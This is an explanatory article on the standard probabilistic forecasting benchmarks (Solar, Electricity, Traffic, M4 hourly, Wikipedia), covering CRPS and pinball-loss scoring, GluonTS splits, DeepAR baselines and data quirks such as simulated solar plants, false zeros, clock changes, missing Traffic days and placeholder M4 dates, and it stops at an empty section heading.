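# Solar, Electricity, Traffic, M4 and Wikipedia: the standard datasets for probabilistic time-series forecasting

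## What is in a probabilistic forecasting benchmark, and how is a forecast scored?

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as one customer's electricity use in each hour of a year. A point forecast gives one number for each future step. A probabilistic forecast gives a probability distribution, which shows how likely a very high or very low value is. Planners need this when an error in one direction does more harm than an error in the other. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, mentions health authorities planning hospital capacity and power-system operators that must balance supply and demand.

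Researchers usually test a new forecasting method on public datasets that earlier papers have used. Five of these are used repeatedly. Solar records the output of solar power plants in Alabama, Electricity records the consumption of individual customers, Traffic records the occupancy of freeways around San Francisco, M4 contains the hourly series from a forecasting competition, and Wikipedia records the daily views of 2,000 pages. A benchmark combines such data with a fixed split into training and test data and a score for the forecasts.

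### One customer, the next 24 hours

Each series in the Electricity dataset is one customer's hourly consumption. The spacing between measurements, here one hour, is the series' frequency. The copy of the dataset that most probabilistic papers use has 5,833 hours of training data per customer, or about eight months. The task is to forecast the 24 hours that follow, and those 24 steps are called the horizon. Before it forecasts, a model receives a stretch of the most recent values, called the context window, which might cover the last two weeks.

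In symbols, let z(t) be the customer's consumption in hour t, T the last observed hour, x the information known in advance (the hour of the day, the day of the week) and Φ the parameters of the model. The model then has to supply

p( z(T+1), …, z(T+24) | z(1), …, z(T), x ; Φ ),

the joint distribution of the next 24 values given the past. This is the predictive distribution.

There are two ways to obtain Φ for the dataset's 370 customers. A local model has separate parameters for each customer, estimated from that customer's history alone. Classical methods such as exponential smoothing are mostly local. A global model has one set of parameters for all 370 customers, estimated from all their histories together. The larger pool of data can support a more complex model, and a global model can also forecast a customer with hardly any history. A global model may still forecast each customer using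 only that customer's past as input, whereas multivariate models forecast all the customers jointly.

Predictive distributions are commonly represented by sample paths or quantiles. Many models produce sample paths, say 100 possible versions of the next day, each with 24 hourly values. Others produce a few quantiles for each hour. The quantile at level 0.9 is the value that the outcome should fall below with probability 0.9. Sample paths carry more information. For example, adding up the 24 values within each path gives 100 totals that approximate the distribution of the whole day's consumption. Hourly quantiles are not enough to calculate this distribution, because they do not specify whether a high value at noon tends to come with a high value at one o'clock.

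### Scoring one quantile by hand

The score for a single quantile is the pinball loss. For a level κ, a predicted quantile q and an outcome y, it is

L(κ, q, y) = (κ − 1) × (y − q) if y is below q, and κ × (y − q) otherwise.

Suppose a model puts the 0.9 quantile of the customer's load at six in the evening at 50 kilowatts. If the load turns out to be 60, the loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it turns out to be 40, the loss is (0.9 − 1) × (40 − 50) = 1. The forecast is off by 10 kilowatts in both cases, but the first loss is nine times as large. It should be larger, because the model gave a load above 50 only a one in ten chance. If 50 were the forecast for the 0.5 quantile instead, the loss would be 5 in both cases, half the absolute error.

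The unequal weights give the true quantile the lowest expected loss. Raising q by one small unit increases the loss by 1 − κ when the outcome lies below q and reduces it by κ when the outcome lies above. These effects balance on average when the outcome falls below q with probability κ, which is the definition of the κ-quantile.

A full predictive distribution has a quantile at every level between 0 and 1. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, averages the pinball loss over all of them and doubles the result:

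CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫₀¹ L(κ, F⁻¹(κ), y) dκ,

where F is the cumulative distribution function of the forecast and F⁻¹(κ) its quantile at level κ. Lower is better. The same number comes out if one integrates, over all values v, the squared difference between F(v) and a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one value, every quantile is that value, and the CRPS is simply the absolute error. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe the CRPS as a generalisation of the absolute error for this reason.

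Three forecasts of the evening load show what the score rewards:

| Forecast | CRPS if the load is 50 | CRPS if the load is 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Anything from 45 to 55, equally likely | 0.83 | 8.33 |
| Anything from 40 to 60, equally likely | 1.67 | 6.67 |

A wide forecast scores slightly worse than a narrow one on an ordinary day, but better by a larger margin on a surprising day. Which of the three forecasts scores best on average depends on how often surprising days occur.

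Now suppose the load is 50 on four days out of five and 60 on the fifth. The three forecasts average 2.0, 2.33 and 2.67. A forecaster who knows the pattern, and puts probability 0.8 on 50 and 0.2 on 60, scores 0.4 when the load is 50 and 6.4 when it is 60, an average of 1.6. No other distribution does better. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the distribution they believe in. It is strictly proper if every other distribution gives them a worse expected score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that the CRPS is strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery write scores as rewards, so higher is better in their formulas, but most of the recent literature treats scores as losses.

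Not every plausible score is proper. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred, with higher scores being better. If she thinks the chance of rain is 0.7 but states a probability r, her expected score is 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r). This is largest at r = 1, so she does best by claiming that rain is certain. A benchmark that used this score would favour overconfident models.

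In practice, papers approximate the integral from a few quantiles and divide the total by the size of the observed values, so the reported scores have no unit.

Calibration and sharpness also describe the quality of a predictive distribution. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, define a forecasting method as calibrated if events to which it gives probability p happen with relative frequency p. Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distributions are, and it depends only on the forecasts, not on the outcomes. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, state that forecasts should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. The CRPS combines calibration and sharpness into one number, so a low value does not by itself establish calibration.

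### The reference set-up

According to Gneiting and Raftery, two methods' scores are directly comparable if they refer to exactly the same set of forecast situations. Otherwise, the difference between the scores reflects both the skill of the methods and the difficulty of the situations. For example, a forecaster in a place with steady weather may score better than a more skilful colleague elsewhere.

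GluonTS, an open-source software library from Amazon Web Services, has done much to give researchers shared conditions for testing time-series forecasts. Alexandrov, Benidis and colleagues (2019) presented it as a toolkit for scientists who build forecasting models with deep learning. It contains ready-made models, code that computes the scores, and a repository of public datasets. A researcher loads a dataset by name and receives a training set, a test set and a description that includes the frequency. Two groups that load the same version of a dataset therefore start from the same data and the same training-test split.

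Kollovieh, Ansari and colleagues (2023) introduced the diffusion model TSDiff in *Predict, Refine, Synthesize*. They tested it on eight GluonTS datasets and listed the datasets' properties in an appendix. Later papers reuse this set-up, in whole or in part. The rows for the five datasets treated here are as follows.

| Dataset | GluonTS name | Series | Median length | Context window | Horizon | Test entries |
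|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | `solar_nips` | 137 | 7,009 hours | 336 hours | 24 hours | 959 |
| Electricity | `electricity_nips` | 370 | 5,833 hours | 336 hours | 24 hours | 2,590 |
| Traffic | `traffic_nips` | 963 | 4,001 hours | 336 hours | 24 hours | 6,741 |
| M4 (hourly) | `m4_hourly` | 414 | 960 hours | 312 hours | 48 hours | 414 |
| Wikipedia | `wiki2000_nips` | 2,000 | 792 days | 360 days | 30 days | 10,000 |

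The other three datasets are Exchange, with 8 daily series of exchange rates; KDDCup, with 270 hourly series on air quality in Beijing and London; and UberTLC, with 262 hourly series of Uber pickups in New York.

A test entry is one series paired with one test window, a held-out horizon on which the forecast is scored. Dividing the last column by the number of series gives seven windows per series in Solar, Electricity and Traffic, five in Wikipedia and one in M4. For the customer above, the benchmark consists of seven separate 24-hour forecasts.

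Unlike the other columns, the context window is a modelling choice that varies between papers. Kollovieh and colleagues train on fixed-length slices cut from the series at random points. Each slice covers 360 hours for hourly data or 390 days for daily data, and the context window is what remains after subtracting the horizon. *EngressionTS* (Tomar, Pathak and Chakraborty, 2026) uses the same GluonTS split, numbers of series and seven windows for Solar, Electricity and Traffic, but gives its models only 24 hours of context. Readers therefore can't tell from the scores alone whether one paper's model was better or had more past data to work from.

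Recent papers still use much of this set-up. The dataset table in *Quantile-Guided Diffusion for Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting* (Omari, Khoury and Schuster, 2026) matches that of Kollovieh and colleagues in the number of series, test entries, median lengths and horizons for all eight datasets. *Scalable Machine Learning Algorithms using Path Signatures* (2025) and *Universal Time Series Generation with Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (2026) use the same eight datasets with GluonTS's splits. *Deterministic Prediction as Global Velocity* (2026) uses five of them, including Solar, Electricity and Traffic, and adds a set of stock returns.

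Other recent papers keep the dataset names but change more of the task. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *TimePre*, use six GluonTS datasets, including Solar, Electricity, Traffic and Wikipedia, with a context window as long as the horizon. They report CRPS for the sum of all the series in a dataset rather than the average CRPS over individual series. *ProtoFlow* (2026) also scores the sum, and replaces the usual horizons with 48 and 96 steps after a context of 96. On Electricity, that means forecasting two or four days, where Kollovieh and colleagues forecast one with TSDiff. Scores from these papers are therefore not directly comparable with TSDiff's.

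### Two baselines

A score of 0.05 is hard to interpret without a simple method's score for comparison. The usual choice is the seasonal naive forecast, which needs no training and repeats the value from one season earlier. For hourly data the season is typically a day, so the forecast for 6 p.m. today is the value at 6 p.m. yesterday. Because this method gives a single value for each hour, its CRPS equals its absolute error.

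DeepAR is the standard trained baseline. Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017) introduced it in *DeepAR* while working at Amazon on forecasting sales of very many products at once. It is a global model built on a recurrent neural network, which processes a series one step at a time and carries an internal state forward. At each hour, the network takes the previous hour's value, the current hour's calendar information and its own state from the hour before, and computes the parameters of a distribution for the current hour, such as a mean and a standard deviation. Training adjusts the network to make the observed values as probable as possible.

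During training the previous value is always known, but in a real forecast the known values end where the horizon begins. From there, DeepAR draws a random value from the distribution it has just computed and uses it as the previous value for the next hour. After 24 draws it has one sample path, and repeating the procedure gives as many paths as needed. Because customers differ greatly in size, Salinas and colleagues also divide each series by a scale factor, equal to one plus the series' average value over the context window, and undo the division in the output.

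The GluonTS version also receives lagged values, such as the load at the same hour on earlier days. Some of these lags reach back well beyond the context window, so the model's input is not limited to that window.

Kollovieh and colleagues report results for both baselines, and Omari and colleagues report DeepAR again three years later on the same five datasets. The figures are CRPS divided by the magnitude of the data. The DeepAR figures are means over three training runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

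| Dataset | Seasonal naive (Kollovieh and colleagues) | DeepAR (Kollovieh and colleagues) | DeepAR (Omari and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 0.512 | 0.389 ± 0.001 | 0.429 ± 0.055 |
| Electricity | 0.069 | 0.054 ± 0.000 | 0.051 ± 0.000 |
| Traffic | 0.221 | 0.099 ± 0.001 | 0.103 ± 0.002 |
| M4 (hourly) | 0.048 | 0.052 ± 0.006 | 0.046 ± 0.006 |
| Wikipedia | 0.410 | 0.231 ± 0.008 | 0.215 ± 0.003 |

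DeepAR more than halves the naive forecast's error on Traffic and nearly halves it on Wikipedia. On Solar and Electricity it lowers the error by only 16 to 26 per cent, depending on the dataset and the paper. Which baseline does better on M4 also depends on the paper. In the first set of runs, DeepAR has a higher error than the naive forecast, which repeats yesterday's values, and in the second it has a lower one, but both differences are smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

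The two DeepAR columns also give a first idea of how much published scores with the same label can differ. On Electricity, they differ by 0.003. For comparison, Omari and colleagues test more than twenty methods on that dataset, and the best scores 0.045, which is 0.006 below their own figure for DeepAR.

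## What do Solar, Electricity and Traffic actually record?

The hourly values in Electricity are meter readings of electricity use, and those in Traffic come from sensors in the road. A computer program generated the hourly solar power values in Solar. The GluonTS copies of all three datasets contain only part of the source data.

| | Solar | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Output of a simulated solar plant | Electricity use of a client | Share of time that vehicles cover a road sensor |
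| Unit | Megawatts | Kilowatts | None (0 to 1) |
| Original spacing | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Period of the source | 2006 | 2011 to 2014 | January 2008 to March 2009 |
| Hours in the source | 8,760 | 35,064 | 10,560 |
| Training hours in the GluonTS copy | 7,009 | 5,833 | 4,001 |

### Solar: plants that do not exist

*Solar Power Data for Integration Studies*, from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (now called NLR), gives the simulated output of about 6,000 hypothetical solar plants every five minutes during 2006. The laboratory created the data so that engineers could study a grid with far more solar power than it had at the time, and chose the plants' locations from its own scenarios for expanding renewable energy. It could not use real measurements because, as Lew, Brinkman and colleagues (2012) explain in *Sub-Hourly Impacts of High Solar Penetrations in the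 Western United States*, researchers had no credible data for large plants across a wide region, especially at intervals shorter than an hour.

Each file name gives the plant's location, type and capacity. For example, `Actual_30.45_-88.25_2006_UPV_70MW_5_Min.csv` is the file for a 70-megawatt plant in Alabama at latitude 30.45 and longitude −88.25, in the far south-west of the state. UPV means a utility-scale plant whose panels turn to follow the sun, and DPV means a distributed installation with fixed panels. The word "Actual" distinguishes the file from those containing forecasts for the same plant, and does not mean that anyone measured the output.

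*Validation of Simulated Irradiance and Power for the Western Wind and Solar* (Hansen, 2012) describes how the laboratory generated such data for the western states. The key quantity is irradiance, the power of the sunlight falling on a square metre.

1. Satellite images supply an estimate of irradiance for each hour and each cell of a 10-kilometre grid. They also show how patchy the clouds around the cell are.
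2. For each hour, the program selects statistics that match this estimate and this degree of patchiness. The statistics come from ground sensors at a few western sites. From them it draws random minute-by-minute values of the clear-sky index, which is irradiance divided by what a cloudless sky would give.
3. It multiplies the index by the cloudless irradiance for that minute. If a cloudless sky would give 800 watts per square metre and the index is 0.6, the result is 480.
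4. It smooths the result, because a cloud takes time to cross a large plant.
5. It converts the smoothed irradiance into electrical power, using the air temperature and the position of the panels.

The clouds of 2006 therefore enter the data through the hourly satellite estimates, while the variation within each hour is random. Averaging to hourly values should cancel much of the random part, but some differences from real weather remain. Hansen compared simulated and measured values of the clear-sky index and found that the simulation has too many small changes from one hour to the next and too few large ones. He considered this minor for a study of the whole western grid, but it matters more in a test of probabilistic forecasts, because the outer quantiles have to cover the large changes. If the Alabama series share the flaw, a model whose intervals are wide enough on Solar could have intervals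 that are too narrow at a real plant.

Hansen's evidence does not cover Alabama. All his measuring sites are in the West, and the simulated irradiance matched poorly at Salt Lake City and Seattle, which are far from the sensors that supplied the statistics. He had no measurements of plant output to test the conversion from irradiance to power, so he only reviewed the method. He also cautions that other uses of the data may need separate validation.

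The benchmark includes 137 of the simulated plants, all in Alabama. According to the archive record *Solar Dataset (10 Minutes Observations)* (2020), Lai and colleagues used this subset in 2017, and the archived version has one value every ten minutes. *High-Dimensional Multivariate Forecasting with Low-Rank Gaussian Copula Processes* (Salinas, Bohlke-Schneider and colleagues, 2019) then used an hourly version with the same number of series, and the GluonTS copies whose names end in `_nips` come from that paper.

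The plants behind these 137 series often share the same weather. Hansen reports that measured clear-sky indices have a correlation of 0.87 for two sites 10 miles apart in Phoenix, Arizona, and 0.39 for two Arizona sites 172 miles apart. The corresponding correlations in the simulation are 0.81 and 0.36. If the Alabama plants were spread evenly over the state, neighbours would be about 20 miles apart, so a bank of cloud would lower the output of many plants together. A model that misjudges one cloudy day will often be wrong for dozens of series at once, so 137 forecasts for the same day provide much less evidence of its accuracy than forecasts for 137 separate days.

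### Nights and clouds

The output is exactly zero at night. *Time Series Dataset*, a web page about the Alabama files, counts 47,252 zeros among the 105,120 readings of the 70-megawatt plant, or 45 per cent. The share of zeros is probably a little lower in hourly data, because an hour that includes sunrise has a positive average even if its first readings are zero.

These hours are easy to predict, but some models can't represent them exactly. A normal distribution gives zero probability to any single value, so a model with normal outputs can only approximate a certain zero with a very narrow distribution. Half of that distribution lies below zero, even though power output can't be negative. A model that can assign probability to exactly zero avoids this problem. The effect of these easy hours on the average score depends on how a paper computes it.

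Sunrise and sunset are nearly as predictable as the night, and Lew and colleagues found that they cause most of the large swings in solar output. Cloud cover during the day is harder to predict. The most useful information for this is a weather forecast, which a grid operator planning for tomorrow would consult. NLR supplies day-ahead forecasts for its simulated plants, and it produced those for the eastern states with a numerical weather model. But the benchmark contains only the power series, so forecasters who use it have to predict the effect of tomorrow's clouds from past output and the calendar.

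For forecasts a few hours ahead, Lew and colleagues assumed that cloudiness persists. If a plant now receives 60 per cent of the cloudless irradiance, they forecast 60 per cent of the cloudless value for the next hour. The seasonal naive forecast repeats yesterday's output, which amounts to assuming yesterday's cloudiness, because the sun is in almost the same position at the same time each day. Cloudiness often changes from one day to the next, which is consistent with the naive forecast's high normalised CRPS on Solar.

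The training series cover 292 days of a single year, so no season appears in them twice. NLR warns users not to treat the year as typical of a site.

### Electricity: meter readings with false zeros

The Electricity dataset contains real consumption data from 370 clients at 15-minute intervals. Trindade (2015) published it as *ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014* through the machine-learning repository of the University of California, Irvine (UCI). Some papers use a reduced version with 321 clients. *Load forecasting through functional clustering and ensemble learning* (Rodrigues and Trindade, 2018) studies clients of a Portuguese energy trading company, including offices, schools, hotels, supermarkets and factories. Some of these clients are public substations, which pass electricity on to many users, and four are cogeneration plants, which produce heat and electricity together.

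The unit is easy to get wrong. A kilowatt (kW) measures the rate at which a client uses electricity, and a kilowatt-hour (kWh) measures an amount. Trindade gives the rate for each quarter-hour and tells users to divide by four to get the amount. If the four readings in an hour are 40, 44, 48 and 52 kW, the client has used 10 + 11 + 12 + 13 = 46 kWh. The average rate is also 46 kW, because the two numbers are always equal over a full hour. Adding the four readings without dividing gives 184, which is neither the average rate nor the amount.

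*TSI-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for filling gaps in time series, labels its hourly version of Electricity in kWh. The label is correct if each hourly value is the average of that hour's four readings. If it is their sum, the values are four times too large. The normalised CRPS is the same either way, because the factor of four appears in both the errors and the observed values and cancels out. However, measuring a forecast's error in kilowatts requires knowing how the hourly values were calculated.

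Trindade states that the dataset has no missing values, but this is true only because zeros take their place. Some clients joined after 2011, and their consumption before they joined is recorded as zero. A single zero could therefore mean that a factory was idle or that it had not yet signed a contract. Slices from these stretches teach a global model that zeros follow zeros. When a slice spans the start of a contract, the context window is full of zeros and is followed by a sudden load that the model could not predict from the client's history. DeepAR's scale factor is never zero, so the model avoids dividing by zero on these slices. The GluonTS copy has only about a sixth of the four years, so the number of these zeros it contains depends on which months it covers.

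Clock changes cause errors in all 370 series at the same time. The readings follow Portuguese local time, and every day in the file has 96 readings. The March day when the clocks go forward has only 23 hours, and the file shows zeros between 1 and 2 a.m. The October day when they go back has 25 hours, and the readings between 1 and 2 a.m. contain two hours of consumption. A client with a steady night load of 30 kW therefore appears to use nothing during that hour in March and 60 kW in October.

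This affects only 8 of the 35,064 hours in the source, but a model that takes the load 24 hours and 168 hours earlier as inputs receives each false value again one day and one week later. If a clock change falls in a test window, the forecasts for that hour are likely to be wrong for every client at once. In principle a model could learn the pattern, because the dates are known in advance, but eight months of training data contain at most one example of each change.

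The clients, which include both schools and factories, also differ greatly in size. Salinas and colleagues observe in their 2019 paper that the series in real collections often differ by several orders of magnitude. They replace each value with its percentile among 100 past values of the same series, then convert that percentile to the corresponding point of a standard normal distribution. A load that exceeds 90 per cent of the client's past values becomes about 1.28, whether it was 9 kW or 9,000 kW. The network then works with numbers of similar size, although large clients still weigh more in the normalised CRPS.

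### What the electricity trader needed

The trading company buys electricity in bulk at changing prices and sells it at fixed rates, so a wrong estimate of its clients' demand costs it money. It has to place its orders for tomorrow by 11 a.m. today, when the latest complete record is yesterday's. It therefore needs forecasts for hours 25 to 48 after the last observation, whereas the benchmark scores hours 1 to 24. Before Rodrigues and Trindade developed their method, the company forecast each day's demand by repeating the consumption of two days earlier.

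The company also needs to forecast the total over all clients, and 370 separate predictive distributions do not determine the distribution of that total. Suppose the forecast error for each client has a standard deviation of 10 kW. If the errors are independent, the error of the total has a standard deviation of about 192 kW, because most of the errors cancel. If the errors are perfectly correlated, it is 3,700 kW. Most models in the benchmark forecast each client separately, and the average CRPS over clients does not show which case applies. Salinas and colleagues built their 2019 model to estimate this dependence between series.

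The benchmark also lacks temperature data. In the Portuguese study, adding it improved forecasts for groups of retailers and shopping malls, but not for factories or substations. The trader could therefore use temperature to forecast some clients' consumption more accurately than the benchmark allows.

### Traffic: how long vehicles cover a sensor

The Traffic data come from PeMS, the California Department of Transportation's Performance Measurement System. *How Different from the Past?* (2025) reports that PeMS has about 40,000 detectors on the state's freeways, which send raw measurements every 30 seconds. The data in *DeCo* (2026) show that PeMS records flow (the number of passing vehicles), speed and occupancy, but the Traffic dataset contains only occupancy.

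Occupancy is the share of time that vehicles cover a sensor, according to *E4GEN* (2026), a study of extreme events in time series. A value of 0.05 over an hour means vehicles covered the sensor for three minutes. Most values are low. At the three neighbouring stations *E4GEN* uses, nine out of ten readings are below 0.097.

Occupancy depends on both the number of vehicles and their speed. If each vehicle must travel 6 metres to clear the sensor, a vehicle moving at 30 metres per second covers it for 0.2 seconds, and 1,500 vehicles in an hour give an occupancy of 0.083. If congestion slows the same 1,500 vehicles to 10 metres per second, occupancy rises to 0.25. A rise in occupancy can therefore mean more vehicles, slower vehicles or both, so a control centre would also need speed data to predict travel times.

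The 963-sensor version of Traffic comes from *PEMS-SF* (Cuturi, 2011), another dataset in the UCI repository. Cuturi downloaded ten-minute measurements of lane occupancy on freeways around San Francisco, from 1 January 2008 to 30 March 2009. He kept only the sensors that worked consistently, so the dataset doesn't test how well a forecasting method handles broken detectors, which a real traffic centre could not avoid. *Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) describes a different Traffic dataset, which has 862 sensors and covers 2015 and 2016.

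Hourly averages also hide short jams. If occupancy is 0.30 for ten minutes and 0.06 for the other fifty, the hourly value is 0.10.

### Missing days

Cuturi built the dataset for identifying the day of the week, not for forecasting. Each example is one day, stored as a table of 963 sensors by 144 readings. He left out public holidays, which makes sense for this task because a Monday without commuters would confuse the classifier. He also removed 9 March 2008 and 8 March 2009, because no sensor recorded data between 2 and 3 a.m. American clocks went forward on both dates, so that hour did not exist. Trindade's file fills the same kind of gap with zeros.

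The period has 455 days and the dataset has 440, so 15 days were removed, the two Sundays and 13 holidays. Cuturi does not list the holidays, but their number matches the US federal holidays in the period, ten in 2008 and three in early 2009. The following examples assume he removed those.

Joining the remaining days into one long hourly series closes the gaps left by the missing days. Lags of 24 and 168 hours then mean 24 and 168 rows back, so a lag that crosses a missing day reaches too far into the past. For example, Memorial Day, Monday 26 May 2008, is missing, so 24 rows back from Tuesday is Sunday.

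| Day to forecast | 24 rows back | 168 rows back |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 27 May | Sunday 25 May | Monday 19 May |
| Wednesday 28 May | Tuesday 27 May | Tuesday 20 May |
| Thursday 29 May | Wednesday 28 May | Wednesday 21 May |
| Friday 30 May | Thursday 29 May | Thursday 22 May |
| Saturday 31 May | Friday 30 May | Friday 23 May |
| Sunday 1 June | Saturday 31 May | Saturday 24 May |
| Monday 2 June | Sunday 1 June | Sunday 25 May |
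| Tuesday 3 June | Monday 2 June | Tuesday 27 May |

The daily lag is wrong only on the Tuesday after the holiday, but the weekly lag is wrong for seven days. This does little harm on most of those days, because one working day resembles another. But the weekly lag for Saturday points to a Friday with its rush hour, and the lag for Monday points to a quiet Sunday. Across the dataset, the weekly lag points to the wrong weekday on 97 of the 440 days, or 22 per cent.

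Weekday features can be wrong for longer. A program might store only the first date, correctly set to Wednesday 2 January 2008, and count forward from there. After the first gap, on 21 January, it labels each day as the day before. Each further gap adds another day to the error, so during 2008 every day of the week is at some point labelled "Saturday". Between Independence Day and Labor Day, the program labels Thursdays as Saturdays and Saturdays as Mondays. After the seventh gap, in October, the labels are correct again for four weeks, until the Veterans Day gap shifts them once more.

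A model can partly make up for this by relying on recent values instead of the label. The clean solution is to store each day's true date and look up lags by date. If the day a week earlier is missing, the lag would have to come from two weeks earlier or be left empty.

### Shuffled days

Cuturi also shuffled the 440 days before dividing them into a training file and a test file. A separate file, `randperm`, contains the permutation. To restore the calendar order, a user has to merge the two files and apply the permutation in reverse. (His description gives 263 days for training and 173 for testing, which makes 436. Since *E4GEN* gets 440 by merging the files, 263 is probably a slip for 267.)

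Some uses do not require the days to be in order. *E4GEN*, for example, treats each day at each station as a separate sample. The order is essential for forecasting, but a program will run without an error even if nobody restores it. The series will still look like traffic, because the busy and quiet hours within each day are in their usual places, but the row before each day will be a random day instead of the actual previous day.

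When the days are in calendar order, a forecast that repeats the previous day uses a working day to predict Saturday and a weekend day to predict Monday, so it uses the wrong type of day 29 per cent of the time. When the days are in random order, this happens 41 per cent of the time (2 × 5/7 × 2/7). A forecast that repeats the value from a week earlier almost never uses the wrong type of day in calendar order, but in random order it also does so 41 per cent of the time.

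Weekday labels would then be useless. A model forecasting from midnight would have no information about whether a working day or a weekend day came next, so the best forecast for 8 a.m. would have two peaks, with about five-sevenths of the probability around the rush-hour value and two-sevenths around the weekend value. The dataset would therefore favour models that can represent two peaks. It would also have leakage, because the training data would include days that actually came after the test days.

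It is unclear whether the GluonTS copy, `traffic_nips`, is in calendar order. In their 2019 paper, Salinas and colleagues list 963 series with 10,413 hourly steps, 147 fewer than in 440 full days, but do not mention the order of the days. The dataset list in Amazon's GluonTS code only maps the name to a function that fetches the data. DeepAR's large lead over the naive forecast on Traffic weakly suggests that the days are in order, since such a lead is easier to achieve when the weekly pattern is intact. This is not proof, because even if the days were shuffled, a model that had learned the average day would beat a forecast that repeats a single random day.

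Anyone who has the file can check whether its days are in calendar order by adding up each day's occupancy and correlating the totals with those of one to seven days earlier. The correlation should be clearly highest at seven days if the days are in calendar order, despite the gaps, and all seven correlations should be close to zero if the order is random. Matching each day's values with Cuturi's original records, which have weekday labels, is a more certain check. A paper that credits its model with learning the weekly pattern of Traffic should report one of these checks.

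## What do M4 and Wikipedia actually record?

The hourly M4 series come from a competition whose organizers hid what each series measures. The Wikipedia series count visits to web pages, and a single news story can multiply those visits overnight. Solar, Electricity and Traffic, by contrast, each contain many series of one known quantity.

### A competition with 100,000 series

M4 is the fourth in a line of forecasting competitions that began in 1982. According to the organisers' page, University of Nicosia's *M4 competition*, it ran from 1 January to 31 May 2018 and used 100,000 real series to find out which methods forecast most accurately. The series are a subset of ForeDeCk, a database compiled by a forecasting research unit in Athens. The *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* (2021), a collection of public datasets, lists their numbers, lengths and horizons:

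| Frequency | Series | Horizon | Shortest series | Longest series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 6 years | 19 | 841 |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 8 quarters | 24 | 874 |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 18 months | 60 | 2,812 |
| Weekly | 359 | 13 weeks | 93 | 2,610 |
| Daily | 4,227 | 14 days | 107 | 9,933 |
| Hourly | 414 | 48 hours | 748 | 1,008 |

The organisers withheld the end of every series, and the lengths in the table include the withheld values. For the longest hourly series, participants received 960 values and had to forecast the next 48. They could also submit prediction intervals. The organisers published the withheld values after the competition, so everyone who has used M4 since then has had access to them.

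The organisers replaced the names of the series with codes such as H1 or D2139 and left out the dates to keep participants from looking up the answers during the competition. Smyl, who won, describes the series as lists of numbers without time stamps (2020), so he could not give his model the day of the week or month of the year for each value.

Participants did know the broad field of each series. The University of Nicosia sorts them into microeconomic data (25,121 series), finance (24,534), macroeconomic data (19,402), industry (18,798), demography (8,708) and "Other" (3,437). Nearly every frequency includes series from all six fields. *Time-LLM* (2023), which adapts a language model to forecasting, assigns a single field to each frequency. It labels the yearly series demographic, although only 1,088 of the 23,000 are.

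### The 414 hourly series

In most probabilistic papers, "M4" means only the hourly series, which make up 0.4 per cent of the competition's data. These papers load `m4_hourly` from Amazon's GluonTS code, which offers each frequency as a separate dataset. *Time-LLM*, by contrast, tests on M4 at all frequencies.

The M4 organisers' table puts all 414 hourly series under "Other", so neither the category nor the values identify what the series measure. In *Forecasting Time Series*, a tutorial for the forecasting library AutoGluon, series H2 starts at 3,124 and H414 has values as low as 17. The tutorial describes one plotted series as belonging to "a single country" but doesn't name the country or the quantity measured. Without the unit, a reader can't judge whether a forecast error of 50 matters or whether a negative value is possible.

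AutoGluon counts 353,500 training values in M4's hourly series. The shortest series has 700 values and the longest 960, and the total fits exactly if 169 series have the shorter length and 245 the longer. Each series would then cover either 29 or 40 days. That is at least 29 daily cycles but only four or five weekly ones, and too short a period for a model to learn anything about the seasons.

### Dates that begin in 1750

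Libraries such as GluonTS need a start date for every series because their models use the hour and the weekday as inputs. M4 participants received no dates, so GluonTS supplies a placeholder. Bau Lab's *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting For CS 7150*, a student project that uses `m4_hourly`, reports that the data start at midnight on 1 January 1750. One AutoGluon tutorial shows the same start time for series H1, whose first values are 605, 586 and 586. Another AutoGluon tutorial uses the start dates that the organisers published after the competition, so the same values begin at noon on 7 January 2015.

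The placeholder date does not affect lags. As long as a series has no gaps, the value 24 rows back is from the same hour of the previous day, whatever date the file shows. Traffic has the opposite problem, because its missing days make some lags point to the wrong day.

Calendar labels are a problem only if the series start at different points in the week. The placeholder date, 1 January 1750, was a Thursday, so if every series really began at noon on a Wednesday, a global model would learn that "Thursday, midnight" stands for Wednesday noon and lose nothing. But the published start dates differ. H1 starts at noon on a Wednesday. H414 has its last training value at 11 a.m. on 6 June 2017, so if it is one of the 960-hour series, it starts at noon on a Thursday. The placeholder label "Saturday" then covers Friday noon to Saturday noon in H1, but Saturday noon to Sunday noon in H414. A global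 model that learns one effect for "Saturday" averages over these different days.

A model can still detect the weekend from past values, because the usual context window for M4 is 312 hours, or 13 days, and always contains at least one full weekend. The placeholder therefore makes the task harder mainly for models that rely on calendar inputs.

Replacing the placeholder with the published dates solves only part of the problem, because those dates are unreliable too:

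- The year has two digits. As OpenML, a repository of machine-learning datasets, points out, "17" could mean 1817, 1917 or 2017. For the hourly series only the last is plausible, but some yearly series go back centuries.
- The order of day and month is unclear. AutoGluon starts H1 on 7 January 2015, while Business Science's *m4 hourly*, a sample of four series for the programming language R, starts H10 on 1 July 2015. Both probably come from the same text, 01-07-15. The two dates happen to fall on a Wednesday, so the weekday is the same under both readings, but one puts the series in winter and the other in summer.
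- The hour may be a default. A tutorial by the Japanese company NTT shows start dates with the time 12:00 even for yearly series, where an hour makes no sense.

The values of H10 are another reason to doubt the hour in its time stamps. According to those time stamps, the series falls every hour from 513 at noon to 422 at 9 p.m. Electricity demand and road traffic usually stay high until the evening, so if H10 measures something similar, its first value probably wasn't recorded at noon. A paper that reports a gain from calendar features on M4 should therefore state which dates it used and check whether the gain remains when the features are removed.

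### Series that reveal each other's future

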